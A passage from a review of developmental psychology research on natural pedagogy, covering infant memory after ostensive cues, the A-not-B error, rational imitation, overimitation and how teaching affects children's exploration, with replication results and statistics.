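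The babies' first looks were longer at a new object than at an unchanged one, whether or not the actress had addressed them. Only 6 of the 24 babies showed the full original pattern, which is about the number expected by chance, since the pattern consists of two comparisons that could each go either way. Total looking time depended on the combination of scene and outcome, but not as the theory predicts. After the reach, babies looked less at an object that had moved than at one that hadn't.

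Csibra then pointed out differences from the original procedure. Yoon and colleagues had excluded babies who looked away at any time while the screens hid the object, but Silverstein and colleagues had excluded only those who looked away as the screens were closing. The original article had also misreported the delay, which was three seconds, not five. For their second attempt, Silverstein and colleagues shortened the delay, added music to hold the babies' attention, and widened the gap between the screens so that babies could see that nothing had crossed it. They also adopted the stricter rule, which none of the babies in their first attempt would have met, and had to test 79 babies to keep 24.

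This time the babies' first looks were about equally long for all three outcomes. Silverstein and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if there is no effect with how probable they are if there is one:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | effect) = 4.12

Someone who had considered an effect and no effect equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at 4.12 / 5.12, or about 80%. Silverstein and colleagues call this moderate evidence, and they call the combined evidence from both attempts moderate to high. The figure depends on how large an effect one expects. They used a standard setting that allows for quite large effects, so the data are weaker evidence against a small one.

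A more serious problem is that the babies in the second attempt showed no memory for anything. Babies who don't react to a completely new object can't show that they remember appearance better than place. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be too insensitive, and suggest developing one that doesn't lose more than half of the babies. But they argue, reasonably, that if small changes to a video can remove the effect, it is less general than natural pedagogy implies.

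Their eye-tracking did show the same differences in attention both times. Babies looked more at the actress's face when she addressed them and more at her hand when she reached. They hardly looked at the object in either case, which may be one reason they remembered so little about it.

### Eye contact alone

Okumura, Kobayashi and Itakura (2016), in *Eye Contact Affects Object Representation in 9-Month-Old Infants*, had already made a simpler comparison, without pointing or reaching. An experimenter sat across a table from each of 28 Japanese babies. She looked either at the baby or about 30 centimetres above the baby's head, then turned to a toy and said "There is a toy." She did this three times before a screen hid the scene.

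Without eye contact, babies looked longer at a new toy and at a toy that had moved than at an unchanged one. With eye contact, they looked longer only at a new toy. Eye contact therefore seemed to make them miss the move, but they noticed a new toy either way, which is half of the double dissociation. According to Silverstein and colleagues, Marno's two experiments with 24 and 80 adults produced the same half.

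Okumura and colleagues accept that eye contact might work by arousing babies rather than by making them expect a message. The babies watched the scene for about the same time in both conditions, but the researchers didn't separate looks at the toy from looks at the experimenter. A baby looking at the experimenter's eyes could have missed where the toy was, but would then probably remember less about its appearance too.

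The effect was also much smaller than the original one. Partial η², the share of the variation that an effect explains once the other effects have been set aside, was 0.41 for Yoon and colleagues and 0.15 for Okumura and colleagues. If the true value is close to 0.15, an experiment with 24 babies would detect the effect only about two times in three, and two such experiments would both miss it about one time in ten. The failed replications are therefore good evidence against an effect as large as the original, but only modest evidence against one as large as Okumura's.

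In *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding*, Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023) registered their predictions in advance and tested eye contact again with 36 German babies. In their videos, a silent woman looked either at the baby or to the side before and after each look at an object. In a second experiment, another 36 babies watched two women who never looked at them. Between looks at the object, the women either faced each other or stood back to back. The table gives the average time, in seconds, that the babies looked at each outcome.

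| What the baby had seen | New object | Moved object | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who looked at the baby | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| A woman who looked to the side | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Two women who looked at each other | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Two women who faced away from each other | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Eye contact made babies look longer at a new object but made no reliable difference when the object had moved. Okumura and colleagues found roughly the opposite half of this double dissociation. In the first experiment, the overall test on looking times just missed significance (p = 0.05002), but the babies' first looks clearly showed the effect of eye contact on new objects.

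The second experiment is a problem for natural pedagogy, because the babies showed the same pattern when nobody had addressed them. A defender could reply that babies also recognize communication between other people and learn from it. That reply would make the theory more like relevance theory, and it fits poorly with Beier and Spelke's finding that babies become sensitive to eye contact between others only after ten months. Perhaps the babies responded to how the women's bodies were positioned, since two people face to face may be more interesting than two people back to back. Thiele and colleagues say that researchers still need to compare these scenes with something non-social that attracts attention.

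### Remembering a place without reacting to it

All these experiments assume that a baby who doesn't look longer at a moved object has forgotten where it was. Research on how other people affect babies' memory makes this doubtful. Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, found that when an eight-month-old and another person had seen an object in different places, the baby expected it to be where the other person had seen it. Twelve-month-olds did not make this mistake. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, nine-month-olds who had watched alongside another person showed no surprise when an object appeared in the wrong place. But the same babies expected that person to reach for it in the right place, so they must have remembered where it was.

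A baby in Okumura's experiment might likewise have known that the toy had moved but not found this worth a longer look. The result would then still be evidence about what babies find important after eye contact, but it wouldn't show what Yoon and colleagues proposed, which is that babies give up remembering an object's location in order to remember its appearance.

### Autistic and non-autistic children

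If memory changes because a child recognizes that someone is communicating, the effect might be weaker in autistic children, who often respond differently to social cues. *Do ostensive cues affect object processing in children with and without autism* (Schuwerk, Bätz and colleagues, 2019) tested this with ten-year-olds. The children watched someone either address them and point to an object or grasp it without addressing them. Then an object's identity or location changed.

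The results were the opposite of what natural pedagogy predicts. After the grasp, children noticed a new object more readily than a moved one, and they noticed a moved object better after ostensive pointing. Autistic and non-autistic children did not differ. Schuwerk and colleagues conclude that autism does not impair these basic links between watching an action and processing an object.

The study is weak evidence about babies because a ten-year-old can describe an object to himself, knows what experiments are like, and may take pointing to mean "remember this spot". But it does suggest that pointing doesn't always draw attention away from an object's location, so the original result probably depends on age or on the details of the task.

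### The A-not-B error

Piaget was the first to study the search error that Vorms and Gergely argued about, in which a baby who has found a toy in place A still searches there after watching an adult hide it in place B. He thought that babies around nine months old still have a fragile understanding that hidden objects continue to exist. But Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, point out that much younger babies look longer at events in which a hidden object seems to have vanished. Babies make the error even when the toy in B is in plain view.

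Other explanations concern memory and habit. Ten-month-olds make more errors when they have to wait five seconds before searching than when they can search at once. Adele Diamond proposed that a baby must both remember during the delay that the toy is at B and suppress the tendency to reach for A. It is less clear why the baby would need to remember where the toy is when it is still visible.

Topál, Gergely and colleagues (2008), in *Infants' perseverative search errors are induced by pragmatic misinterpretation*, tested the idea that babies mistake the game for a lesson. Experimenters normally smile at the baby, catch his eye and talk to him while they hide the toy. When the experimenter did all this, 81% of the searches by ten-month-olds at B were errors. When she left out these cues, the figure was 41%. (Dogs also make more errors when the person hiding the object addresses them, as Topál,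 Gergely and colleagues (2009) report in *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants*.)

This is a large difference, but with two hiding places a baby who searches at random will be wrong half the time. Dunn and Bremner therefore ask whether the babies had become more accurate or just confused. In the condition without cues, the experimenter sat sideways to the baby with her arms turned towards him, and this odd behaviour might have distracted or upset him. In another condition the toys moved through a curtain that hid her, and errors were again close to half. One way to tell whether the babies were guessing is to count how many times in a row each one searches in the wrong place. A baby who is guessing should soon find the toy, whereas one who thinks it is in A may keep looking there. Dunn and Bremner note that Topál and colleagues didn't report these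 counts.

### A habit or a lesson?

Spencer, Dineva and Smith (2009), in *Comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors Are Induced by Pragmatic Misinterpretation"*, explained the same results without any lesson. In their kind of model, each reach to A leaves a trace that makes another reach to A more likely. Watching the adult hide the toy in B leaves an impression too, but it fades during the delay. Put very simply, the baby reaches for A if

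h > s × d

where h is the strength of the habit, s is the strength of the impression from B, and d is the fraction of it that survives the delay. Suppose h is 4 and d is one half. A baby who watched carefully might have an impression of 10, which fades to 5, so he reaches for B. If the adult's smiling and talking reduced it to 6, it fades to 3, and he reaches for A. The real model treats space as continuous and includes random variation, so that it can produce percentages of errors. Spencer and colleagues reproduced the babies' performance by assuming that they encode locations more weakly when social cues are present.

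In *Response to comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors"*, Topal, Toth and colleagues (2009) argued that this model isn't a viable alternative to natural pedagogy because the two predict different behaviour in some situations. Those differences make it possible to test the theories against each other, but only the results of such tests can show which is right.

Gergely cited one such result, from a 1978 experiment, during the blog debate on Cognition and Culture's *Pedagogy Week*. On the first trial at B, 11 of 12 babies searched in the wrong place when the toy stayed the same, but only 4 of 12 did when the experimenter switched to a different toy. A habit of reaching to A should not depend on the toy, whereas a lesson about where one kind of toy belongs should not apply to another kind. This is a good argument against habit as the whole explanation. It is less effective against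 Spencer and colleagues' account, because a new toy is interesting, and a baby who watches it more closely will form a stronger impression of B.

The two accounts may also be closer than either side suggests. Spencer and colleagues assume weaker memory for places, and Okumura and colleagues seemed to find it after eye contact. Under natural pedagogy, the memory is weaker because places rarely matter in a lesson, but distraction is a simpler explanation.

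Dunn and Bremner tested 48 nine-month-olds with the usual friendly procedure, changing only where the experimenter looked after hiding the toy in B. Fewer babies made errors when she looked at B than when she looked straight ahead. When she looked at A, babies made longer runs of errors and looked at her more often, as if to ask for help. So babies use the adult's behaviour to decide where to search. But they seem to use it to find out where the toy is now, which fits Tomasello's view of communication at least as well as it fits a bias towards general lessons. In Spencer's model, an adult's gaze would also help, by strengthening the baby's impression of B.

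### Likes and dislikes

A lesson can also generalize from one person to another, as in Csibra and Gergely's example of the adult who makes a disgusted face at a bowl of olives. In 2007 Gergely, Katalin Egyed and Ildikó Király reported that 14-month-olds tended to treat adults' emotional expressions as information about the objects rather than about each adult's taste. Because the adults addressed the babies throughout, the experiment couldn't show that ostensive cues caused this tendency.

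In 2013, Egyed, Király and Gergely compared how 18-month-olds interpreted an adult's preferences when she addressed them and when she didn't. The adult showed that she liked one object and disliked another, and then either she or a different person asked the child for one of them. Children she had addressed tended to give the different person the object she had liked. Those she hadn't addressed didn't assume that the new person would share her preference, but they did use it when choosing for her.

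The last result shows that the children had noticed and remembered her preference even when she hadn't addressed them, so inattention can't explain why they didn't apply it to someone else. Sperber's explanation could still account for the findings. An adult who turns to a child and beams at an object is more or less recommending it, and a recommendation is pointless if the object is good only for the person who makes it. The experiment is good evidence that toddlers interpret communicated and uncommunicated feelings differently, but it doesn't show that they need a special bias to do so.

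### What an artefact is for

A tool's function is often cognitively opaque, so it is the sort of knowledge that natural pedagogy is about. *Communicative Function Demonstration induces kind-based artifact representation in preverbal infants* (Futó, Téglás and colleagues, 2010) tested whether a demonstration leads ten-month-olds to sort objects by function. In the task, objects come out from behind a screen one at a time. If a duck comes out and goes back, and then a ball does the same, an adult concludes that there are two things behind the screen. Twelve-month-olds seem to conclude this too, but ten-month-olds usually don't unless someone names the objects.

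In the videos, a woman's voice greeted the baby in infant-directed speech. A hand then brought out a box from behind a screen and turned its dial, which made it play a tune. The hand put the box back, brought out another from the other side of the screen, and pulled its handle, which made lights flash. When the screen lifted, 11 of 12 babies looked longer if there was one box behind it than if there were two (12.3 seconds against 7.1 on average), apparently because they expected two. Twelve babies who saw only the final displays tended to look longer at two boxes.

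Futó and colleagues then replaced the speech with artificial sounds of similar pitch and rhythm, and the babies no longer showed a clear expectation. They also did not expect two boxes when the voice greeted them but the dial and handle moved by themselves. The babies seemed to need both someone addressing them and a hand using the object.

One experiment used a single box with both a dial and a handle. It came out from behind a screen on one side and played its tune, then came out on the other side and flashed its lights. When the screen lifted, 11 of 12 babies looked longer at this box than at two boxes they had never seen, one with only the dial and the other with only the handle and lights. Futó and colleagues conclude that babies took each function to define a kind of object, and so thought they had seen two objects.

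Greater attention doesn't easily explain this mistake, because a baby who looked more carefully should have been more likely to notice that the box was the same. However, every baby who saw the demonstrations with the single box also heard the greeting, so we don't know whether babies would make the same mistake if nobody addressed them. It would also help to know what they expect when the single box does the same thing on both sides.

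### The banana-healer

People keep believing general statements in spite of exceptions. Someone who knows that dogs have four legs doesn't change his mind when he meets one with three. Hernik and Csibra (2015), in *Infants learn enduring functions of novel tools from action demonstrations*, used this to test whether babies had learned something general. They showed 13-month-olds two upturned flowerpots. When a pair of hands lowered one pot over a peeled banana and twisted it, the banana came out unpeeled. The other pot did the opposite. (Neither works outside a video.)

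Sixteen babies watched each pot four times while a woman they had just met talked to them in infant-directed speech. They then looked longer when a pot had the wrong effect. Another 16 heard an unfamiliar voice address "ladies and gentlemen" in a flat tone. In the first pair of test videos, 12 of these babies also looked longer at the wrong effect, so babies can learn what a tool does without anyone addressing them. But in the second pair only 5 did. Hernik and Csibra suspected that seeing a pot have the wrong effect once had been enough to change these babies' minds.

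They checked this with 32 new babies, who saw one exception before the test. Of the 16 babies the voice had addressed, 11 still looked longer at the wrong effect, compared with 4 of the 16 others (p = 0.032). Butler and Markman had found that four-year-olds resist counterexamples in a similar way.

Babies who had learned a general fact would be expected to resist exceptions, but so would babies who remembered the demonstrations better. A baby who remembers all four demonstrations of a pot and one exception should still think the pot usually works, while one who remembers only one or two demonstrations has much less reason to. Both groups watched almost all of the videos, though they may have listened to them or thought about them differently. The voices also differed in familiarity, tone and wording, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

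The test also used the same two flowerpots throughout, so it shows that babies expected each pot to keep its function, but not that they expected similar pots to work the same way.

### Objects as symbols

In *Nonverbal generics*, a 2015 review of such findings, Csibra and Rubeena Shamsudheen argue that when someone demonstrates something with an object, a baby can treat the object as a symbol of its kind, much as a drawing of a heart in a biology textbook stands for hearts in general. A baby who takes a toy to stand for all such toys has little reason to remember where on the table it was.

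The idea explains how babies could learn general facts before they know any words for kinds. It also covers the object-and-place experiments and the work on functions, which otherwise look different. But it can't be more secure than those findings. A baby could also generalize from an example without thinking of it as a symbol, just as a rat that gets sick after eating one piece of cheese may avoid the next.

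A direct test would show infants a hidden property of one object, with or without ostensive cues, and then check whether they expect another object of the same kind to have it. The experiments by Yoon, Futó and Hernik and their colleagues address this question indirectly, by measuring what infants notice, how many objects they expect, and how easily they give up a belief.

### Ranking the findings

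Other laboratories have generally not reproduced the results that would be hardest to explain without a genericity bias. The table gives more weight to sample size and replication than to elegance of design, so it lists the original double dissociation last.

| Finding, best supported first | Sample and replication | Openness to a simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| After eye contact, babies react more to a new object than to a moved one | 28 babies in Japan and 36 in Germany; not found in two British samples of 24 who saw several cues at once | High, since babies do the same when two other people look at each other |
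| Babies make more A-not-B errors when the adult addresses them | Dunn and Bremner's 48 babies confirm that her gaze matters, but not that babies take the game for a lesson | High, since cues may distract babies or their absence may confuse them |
| Babies whom someone has addressed keep their beliefs about a tool after an exception | 16 per group; similar results in two experiments by the same team | Moderate, since they may just remember the demonstrations better |
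| Toddlers whom an adult has addressed expect other people to share her likes | No known independent replication | Low for attention, higher for ordinary interpretation of what the adult meant |
| Babies count objects by the functions that someone demonstrates | 12 per condition; no known independent replication | Low for the single box with two functions, though no group saw it without a greeting |
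| Communication improves memory for an object's appearance and worsens memory for its place | 24 babies; two failed replications, and two later studies that each found a different half | Low for general alertness, but pointing and reaching may direct attention differently |

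## Experiments on what older children copy and explore after being taught

From about their first birthday, children can show what they have learned from a demonstration by doing it themselves, so researchers no longer have to rely on how long they look. In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 1988, Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and lit up a box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, two thirds of the babies did the same, although no baby in a control group did. Their copying is odd because they could have used their hands.

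### Lighting a lamp with the forehead

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suggested that the babies had noticed that the adult's hands were free. They repeated the experiment with 27 babies. In both groups the adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket. For 13 babies she hung it over her shoulders and left her hands free, and for the other 14 she held it closed with both hands. Then she lit the lamp with her forehead three times. A week later, 69% of the babies who had seen her with free hands used their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. (The 2001 paper gives 75% and 27%, but its own counts of babies match the lower figures, which the researchers published a year later.)

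They called this rational imitation. On their account, babies expect people to pursue a goal by the most efficient means available. An adult clutching a blanket has a good reason to use her head, but the baby doesn't share that reason, so he uses his hands. If her hands are free and she still uses her head, that way may have some advantage, so the baby tries it. The babies who didn't copy her had not simply forgotten what she did, since six of the 11 non-imitators in the blanket group pointed at her, often smiling or giggling.

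However, every baby in both groups also lit the lamp by hand. Most of those who copied the adult used their hands first, so they knew the easy way worked before they tried the awkward one. Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), in *Beyond rational imitation*, acknowledged that the explanation is also almost impossible to refute, because it appeals to rationality both when babies copy the head touch and when they don't.

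### The same lamp without ostensive cues

Király and colleagues proposed that the babies had treated the demonstration as a lesson. A baby addressed by an adult expects to learn what the lamp is for and how people use it. If the adult's hands are occupied, he learns that touching the lamp lights it, and her occupied hands explain why she used her head. If her hands are free, he has no such explanation, so he takes the head touch to be part of the lesson. Jacob explains this by what is new to the baby, who has already seen whether the adult could use her hands. This account also explains why babies use their hands first. They have learned two goals, touching the lamp and touching it with the head, and they fulfil the easier one first.

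To test this, the researchers compared two settings with 69 babies. In one, the adult called the baby's name and made eye contact between head touches. In the other, the baby was playing with a parent about two metres away when the adult came in without looking at or speaking to the baby. She sounded a buzzer to get the baby's attention, and a hidden light showed her when the baby was watching. When the adult addressed the babies, more of them copied the head touch if her hands were free (p = 0.018). When she didn't address them, whether her hands were free made no significant difference (p = 0.489). The effect of free hands differed significantly between the two settings (p = 0.012).

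The settings differed in more than the ostensive cues, since one involved a greater distance, a buzzer and a parent to play with. But the babies watched the demonstration for roughly as long in both, and those who copied it watched no longer than those who didn't (about 34 seconds each).

The adult had also stayed in the room for the test only if she had addressed the baby earlier, so babies might have used their heads to please her. A second experiment with 45 babies therefore varied whether she was present at the test, a week after she had shown them the head touch. Her presence made no significant difference, though a modest one could easily go undetected in groups of about 15. In another condition, she addressed the babies but stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, which stayed dark. Fewer babies copied her, so ostensive cues don't make babies copy just any movement.

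The copying was not very exact. Of the 28 babies who used their heads in the first experiment, only three began with the forehead. Ten used their mouths, and eight brought their heads within ten centimetres of the lamp, which counted as using the head. Király and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the babies had learned a goal rather than automatically reproducing a movement. But one-year-olds put a lot of things in their mouths, so some of these babies may not have been copying anyone. Meltzoff's control group suggests that babies don't often do this with such a box.

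### A distracting blanket

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed that an adult wrapped in a blanket looks strange, and that babies looking at the blanket take in less of what she does with her head. They repeated the two original conditions and added two more. In one, the adult wrapped herself up at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played with the baby by kicking a ball, so that the baby was used to the blanket by the time she lit the lamp. In the other, her hands were free but she put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table.

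Most of the babies copied the head touch after watching the adult manage without her hands for five minutes. If babies reason about what the adult is able to do, few should have copied it, because those five minutes should have made the reason for the head touch especially obvious.

| Study | Adult's situation | Babies who used their heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | Hands free | 9 of 13 (69%) |
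| Gergely and colleagues | Holding the blanket | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Beisert and colleagues | Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Beisert and colleagues | Holding the blanket | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Beisert and colleagues | Holding the blanket since the warm-up | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Beisert and colleagues | Hands free, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The smiley faces are weaker evidence for distraction, because the result with them did not differ significantly from the result in either original condition. The result with the familiar blanket is hard to reconcile with rational imitation. It is also hard to reconcile with a third explanation, from Markus Paulus and colleagues, who argued that babies copy the head touch when the adult's posture matches their own. Babies have to lean on their hands to bend down to the lamp, and the adult's hands were on the table only when they were free.

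Király and colleagues replied that the blanket was just as odd when the adult ignored the babies, yet it made no significant difference to their copying in that condition. This is a fair point, although babies playing with a parent may already have been distracted. The two sets of results are compatible in any case. Beisert and colleagues called every baby by name and said "Look what I am doing!", so their experiment tests whether babies consider the adult's reasons, not whether being addressed matters. Babies might copy whatever they notice in a lesson without working out why the adult did it that way.

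The basic effect of free hands may also be less reliable than its fame suggests. Several teams have found that infants copy the head touch more often when the adult's hands are visibly free, but *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports that 10 of 20 sixteen-month-olds copied it when the hands were covered and 4 of 10 when they were visible. This difference is in the opposite direction, though ten babies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

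Babies' willingness to copy also depends on how reliable the adult has been, which gives them some protection against a misleading teacher. *The development of social learning* (Ishikawa and Itakura, 2024) describes an experiment in which babies first saw an adult look delighted at the contents of a container. If the container turned out to be empty, they were less likely to copy her head touch afterwards.

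### Copying what the adult has not already said

If children treat a demonstration as communication, they should pay most attention to the part that is new to them. In 2009 Victoria Southgate, Coralie Chevallier and Csibra tested this with 18-month-olds. An adult made a toy animal hop or slide into a toy house, and the child then had a turn. Children were more likely to copy the hopping or sliding if the adult had told them beforehand that the animal would end up in the house, so that only the movement was new.

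Children copied the hopping more when the adult had already communicated the destination to them, but not when they had discovered it for themselves. Knowing about the house, and so having more attention to spare for the hopping, therefore does not explain the difference. Increased alertness alone would not easily explain it either. The result fits natural pedagogy, but it fits Sperber's explanation in terms of relevance at least as well.

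### Steps that do nothing

When children copy steps that plainly don't affect the result, such as tapping a box before opening it, psychologists call it overimitation. In 2011 Daphna Buchsbaum and colleagues studied how preschoolers decide which steps to copy. An adult performed several sequences of actions on a toy, and some of the sequences made it play music. By comparing them, a child could work out that only the last part was necessary. When the adult seemed not to know how the toy worked, children often performed only that part, even though nobody had shown it to them on its own. When she presented herself as a knowledgeable teacher, they were more likely to copy the entire sequence.

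Both groups saw the same evidence about the toy, so the children must have taken the adult's knowledge into account. Someone who is experimenting will include useless steps by accident, but a teacher who knows how the toy works probably has a reason for a step she includes every time.

The reason for an action may be social convention rather than mechanical need. Király and colleagues cite a study by Ben Kenward in which preschoolers copied actions they had already found to be unnecessary, because they took them to be the proper way to do the task. Using a fork, for example, is good manners even when the food could be eaten without one. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity*, children copied inefficient actions more faithfully, and were more likely to teach them to others, after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always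 does it".

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, cite two studies in which children kept using an inefficient method that an adult had taught them, even though they had seen someone else use a better one without addressing them. By contrast, Pinkham and Jaswal's toddlers ignored a lesson once they had found their own way to switch on a lamp. Children may trust a lesson over what they happen to see other people do, but not over what they have done themselves.

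Some copying is purely social. In a 2011 study by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank, one adult showed four-year-olds a method with unnecessary steps and another showed them a shorter one. The children included the unnecessary steps more often when the adult who had demonstrated them handed over the apparatus. They sometimes included those steps with the other adult too, so a wish to please can explain only part of their behaviour. Experimenters who want to know what children have learned from a lesson should therefore test them with the teacher out of the room.

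### What a teacher leaves out

In their 2011 paper *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues studied a possible drawback of learning from a teacher. They gave preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions, one of which was a squeak made by pulling a tube. In one group, an adult said she would show the children how the toy worked, then made it squeak. In a second, she acted as if she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. A third group got the same lesson as the first, but the adult broke off right after the squeak, saying she had to go and do something. A fourth group saw no demonstration. Each child then played with the toy alone.

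The children who had received the complete lesson spent most of their time making the toy squeak. They tried fewer other things and found fewer of the remaining functions than the children in the other three groups, who explored widely.

This was a sensible response to what they had seen. An adult who knows the toy and wants to explain it would presumably have mentioned a light or a hidden mirror, so since she showed only the squeaker, there is probably nothing else to find. Her silence is much weaker evidence if she found the squeaker by accident, because she may not know what else the toy does, or if she had to leave before she could finish. Bayesian models of teaching make the same prediction.

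The inference is reliable only when the lesson is complete, and few lessons are. The squeaker lesson was true and the teacher meant well, but the children were still worse at finding out about the toy than if she had shown them nothing. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* suggests that this drawback may be especially serious for people who move around a lot and have to adapt quickly, which might help explain why hunter-gatherers seldom teach older children.

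The interrupted lesson is hard for the attention account to explain, because the adult addressed the child and drew attention to the squeaker just as she did in the completed lesson. The only difference was whether she seemed to have finished. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing her teach another adult. This makes sense if they were considering what the pupil needed to know. Another child probably knows as little about the toy as they do, so the teacher would have shown him everything, whereas an adult may already know the other functions. The second experiment also shows that children can reason about a lesson without an ostensive cue aimed at them.

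### Finding it yourself

Zsoldos and Király repeated three of the original conditions with Hungarian children aged four to six and added two in which children found the first function on their own. The toy could squeak, light up, lift a ladybird up a tube and show a turtle through a periscope. In the new conditions, the experimenter took the toy away as soon as the child found one function. Some children then heard "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and others heard only "Super." Each row of the table represents 32 children, and another 20 played without intervention.

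| How the child learned the first function | Share of play spent on it | Different actions tried | Other functions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter demonstrated it and said this was how to play | 52% | 4.4 | 0.72 |
| The experimenter demonstrated it, then broke off | 29% | 6.2 | 1.34 |
| The child found it and heard that this was how to play | 53% | 5.8 | 1.09 |
| The child found it and heard only "Super" | 43% | 6.1 | 1.03 |

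The first two rows repeat the original finding. After a complete lesson, children found about half as many of the three remaining functions as after an interrupted lesson (p = 0.007). In the third row, which is new, children who heard that their own discovery was the way to play spent as much time on it as children who had received a demonstration, but they still tried nearly as many other things as children who heard only "Super". Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching limits exploration only if the teacher gives the demonstration.

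If children reason about what a teacher leaves out, we would expect them to treat a demonstration differently from an accidental discovery. A teacher who demonstrates a function has chosen it from everything she could have shown, which gives the child reason to think that nothing else is worth finding. He has less reason to think so if he finds the function by accident and she approves, because she didn't choose it.

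The conclusion is a little stronger than the data justify, though. Children in the two taught groups tried fewer different actions on average than those in the two untaught groups (5.1 against 6.1), and a model based only on whether children were taught fitted the number of actions better than one that also included who had found the function. The researchers also had to replace ten children who wouldn't or couldn't find a function by themselves, which may have left keener explorers in the last two rows. Still, some ways of teaching seem to limit exploration less. Zsoldos and Király cite earlier work in which an adult asked children an open question about a toy, and the children learned what she wanted them to without exploring less.

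### One magnet, shown in three ways

In 2012 Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman asked whether preschoolers generalize an object's property more when someone shows it to them on purpose. Across three experiments with 224 children aged three and four, an adult revealed that an unfamiliar object could pick up paperclips. Sometimes she appeared to discover this by accident, sometimes she picked them up deliberately but without addressing the child, and sometimes she caught the child's eye and demonstrated it for him. The clips stuck to the object the same way each time. The researchers then gave the child more objects that looked the same but weren't magnetic, and watched how persistently he tried to pick up clips with them.

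A child who thinks that all such objects are magnetic will keep trying the others for longer than one who thinks that only the first is. Four-year-olds persisted most after the demonstration that was meant for them. Three-year-olds persisted about as much after the action that was deliberate but not meant for them as after the demonstration, and only the accident made them more doubtful.

This experiment comes close to the direct test of the genericity bias that is missing from the work with babies, because it uses new objects of the same kind. Four-year-olds drew a stronger conclusion from the same event when it was done for their benefit. They may have watched more closely when the adult addressed them, but children need little concentration to notice paperclips hanging from an object.

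The age difference is hard to reconcile with natural pedagogy. If babies are born ready to treat communicated information as general, three-year-olds should already distinguish between an adult who shows them something and one who just does it in front of them. Perhaps a three-year-old sitting across the table from an adult assumes that everything the adult does deliberately is meant for him. Or perhaps children gradually learn what teachers do, as Heyes would expect.

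Ishikawa and Itakura conclude from their review that children benefit less from ostensive cues as they grow up, but go on choosing whom to learn from. For example, they mention that 20-month-olds follow gaze equally well with and without eye contact, and that three-year-olds preferred to copy an adult who used tools in the conventional way, whether or not she had addressed them. Four-year-olds may no longer need eye contact to follow someone's gaze or learn an action, but Butler and Markman's results, like those of Bonawitz and colleagues, suggest that being taught still affects what children conclude.

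### Taught actions and easy actions

A toddler may notice that an adult is addressing him without considering what she knows or why she chose to show him one thing rather than another. Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020) distinguish these two abilities in the title of their conference paper on overimitation and causal reasoning, *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*. The preschoolers who stopped exploring a toy needed the second ability. If toddlers lack it, a newborn's preference for eye contact is poor evidence that he can learn from a lesson as a four-year-old does, and the difference between Butler and Markman's two age groups is less surprising.

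Other experiments test which actions children pass on. In 2015 Vredenburgh and colleagues reported that two-year-olds who had learned two actions on a toy were more likely to show a newcomer the one an adult had taught them. Bazhydai and colleagues (2020) tested the strength of this preference by making the taught action harder. One adult looked at the child, said "Look at this! This is how you do it!" and demonstrated a fiddly action, such as pressing a hidden button with a tool. Another adult kept her eyes on the toy, said "What's this? Oh, that's how you do it" to herself, and pressed a button on the surface. A third adult, who had been out of the room, then asked the child to show her how to play.

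The 31 children tended to show her the easy action first (p = 0.01). When they had tried the actions earlier, the easy one had worked in 98% of trials and the hard one in only 15%. The result is therefore only weak evidence against teaching, since a child who wants to show someone how a toy works might start with the part he can do. The researchers reply that most children attempted both actions, and that 12 of the 16 trials in which a child began with the hard action involved one he had failed at before. Those figures show that failure didn't stop children from trying the hard action, but it could still have made them less likely to try it first.

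The second experiment is a bigger problem for the theory. In it, 31 new children showed no preference for the taught action over an equally difficult one. The Bayes factor of 3.86 is moderate evidence for no effect.

However, the untaught condition contained a good deal of teaching. After each demonstration, the adult put the toy in front of the child and asked, "Can you do it?", even if she had ignored him until then. Both adults' remarks also implied that there was a right way to use the toy. A two-year-old could easily have concluded that both adults were teaching him, and the researchers acknowledge that the children may have experienced the whole session as one lesson. As Silverstein points out, the theory of natural pedagogy includes no explicit claim about what children pass on. The results are good evidence that the preference Vredenburgh and colleagues found is fragile, but only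 indirect evidence about how children learn.

### A demonstration interrupted by a phone

Adults use many kinds of evidence to tell that someone isn't talking to them. If a passer-by says "Hi, how are you?" and you then notice an earpiece, you don't reply. Flatebø, Óturai and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for adult smartphone use affecting attribution of communicative intention*, tested whether toddlers of 17 to 19 months similarly infer that a person on a phone isn't communicating with them. Toddlers might have learned to do so because parents who use their phones around children often break eye contact, answer late, and smile at things the child can't see.

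The researchers ran the experiment over Zoom during the COVID-19 pandemic, with props that parents made from socks and paper. In a video, a woman smiled, waved and said "Hi." She then interrupted herself, either by texting and swiping on her phone or by adjusting the strap of her wristwatch. Afterwards, without looking up at the child, she covered a ball of socks with a sheet of paper, picked it up through the paper, and dropped it onto another sheet. The researchers expected toddlers to copy this roundabout method less faithfully if she had used the phone.

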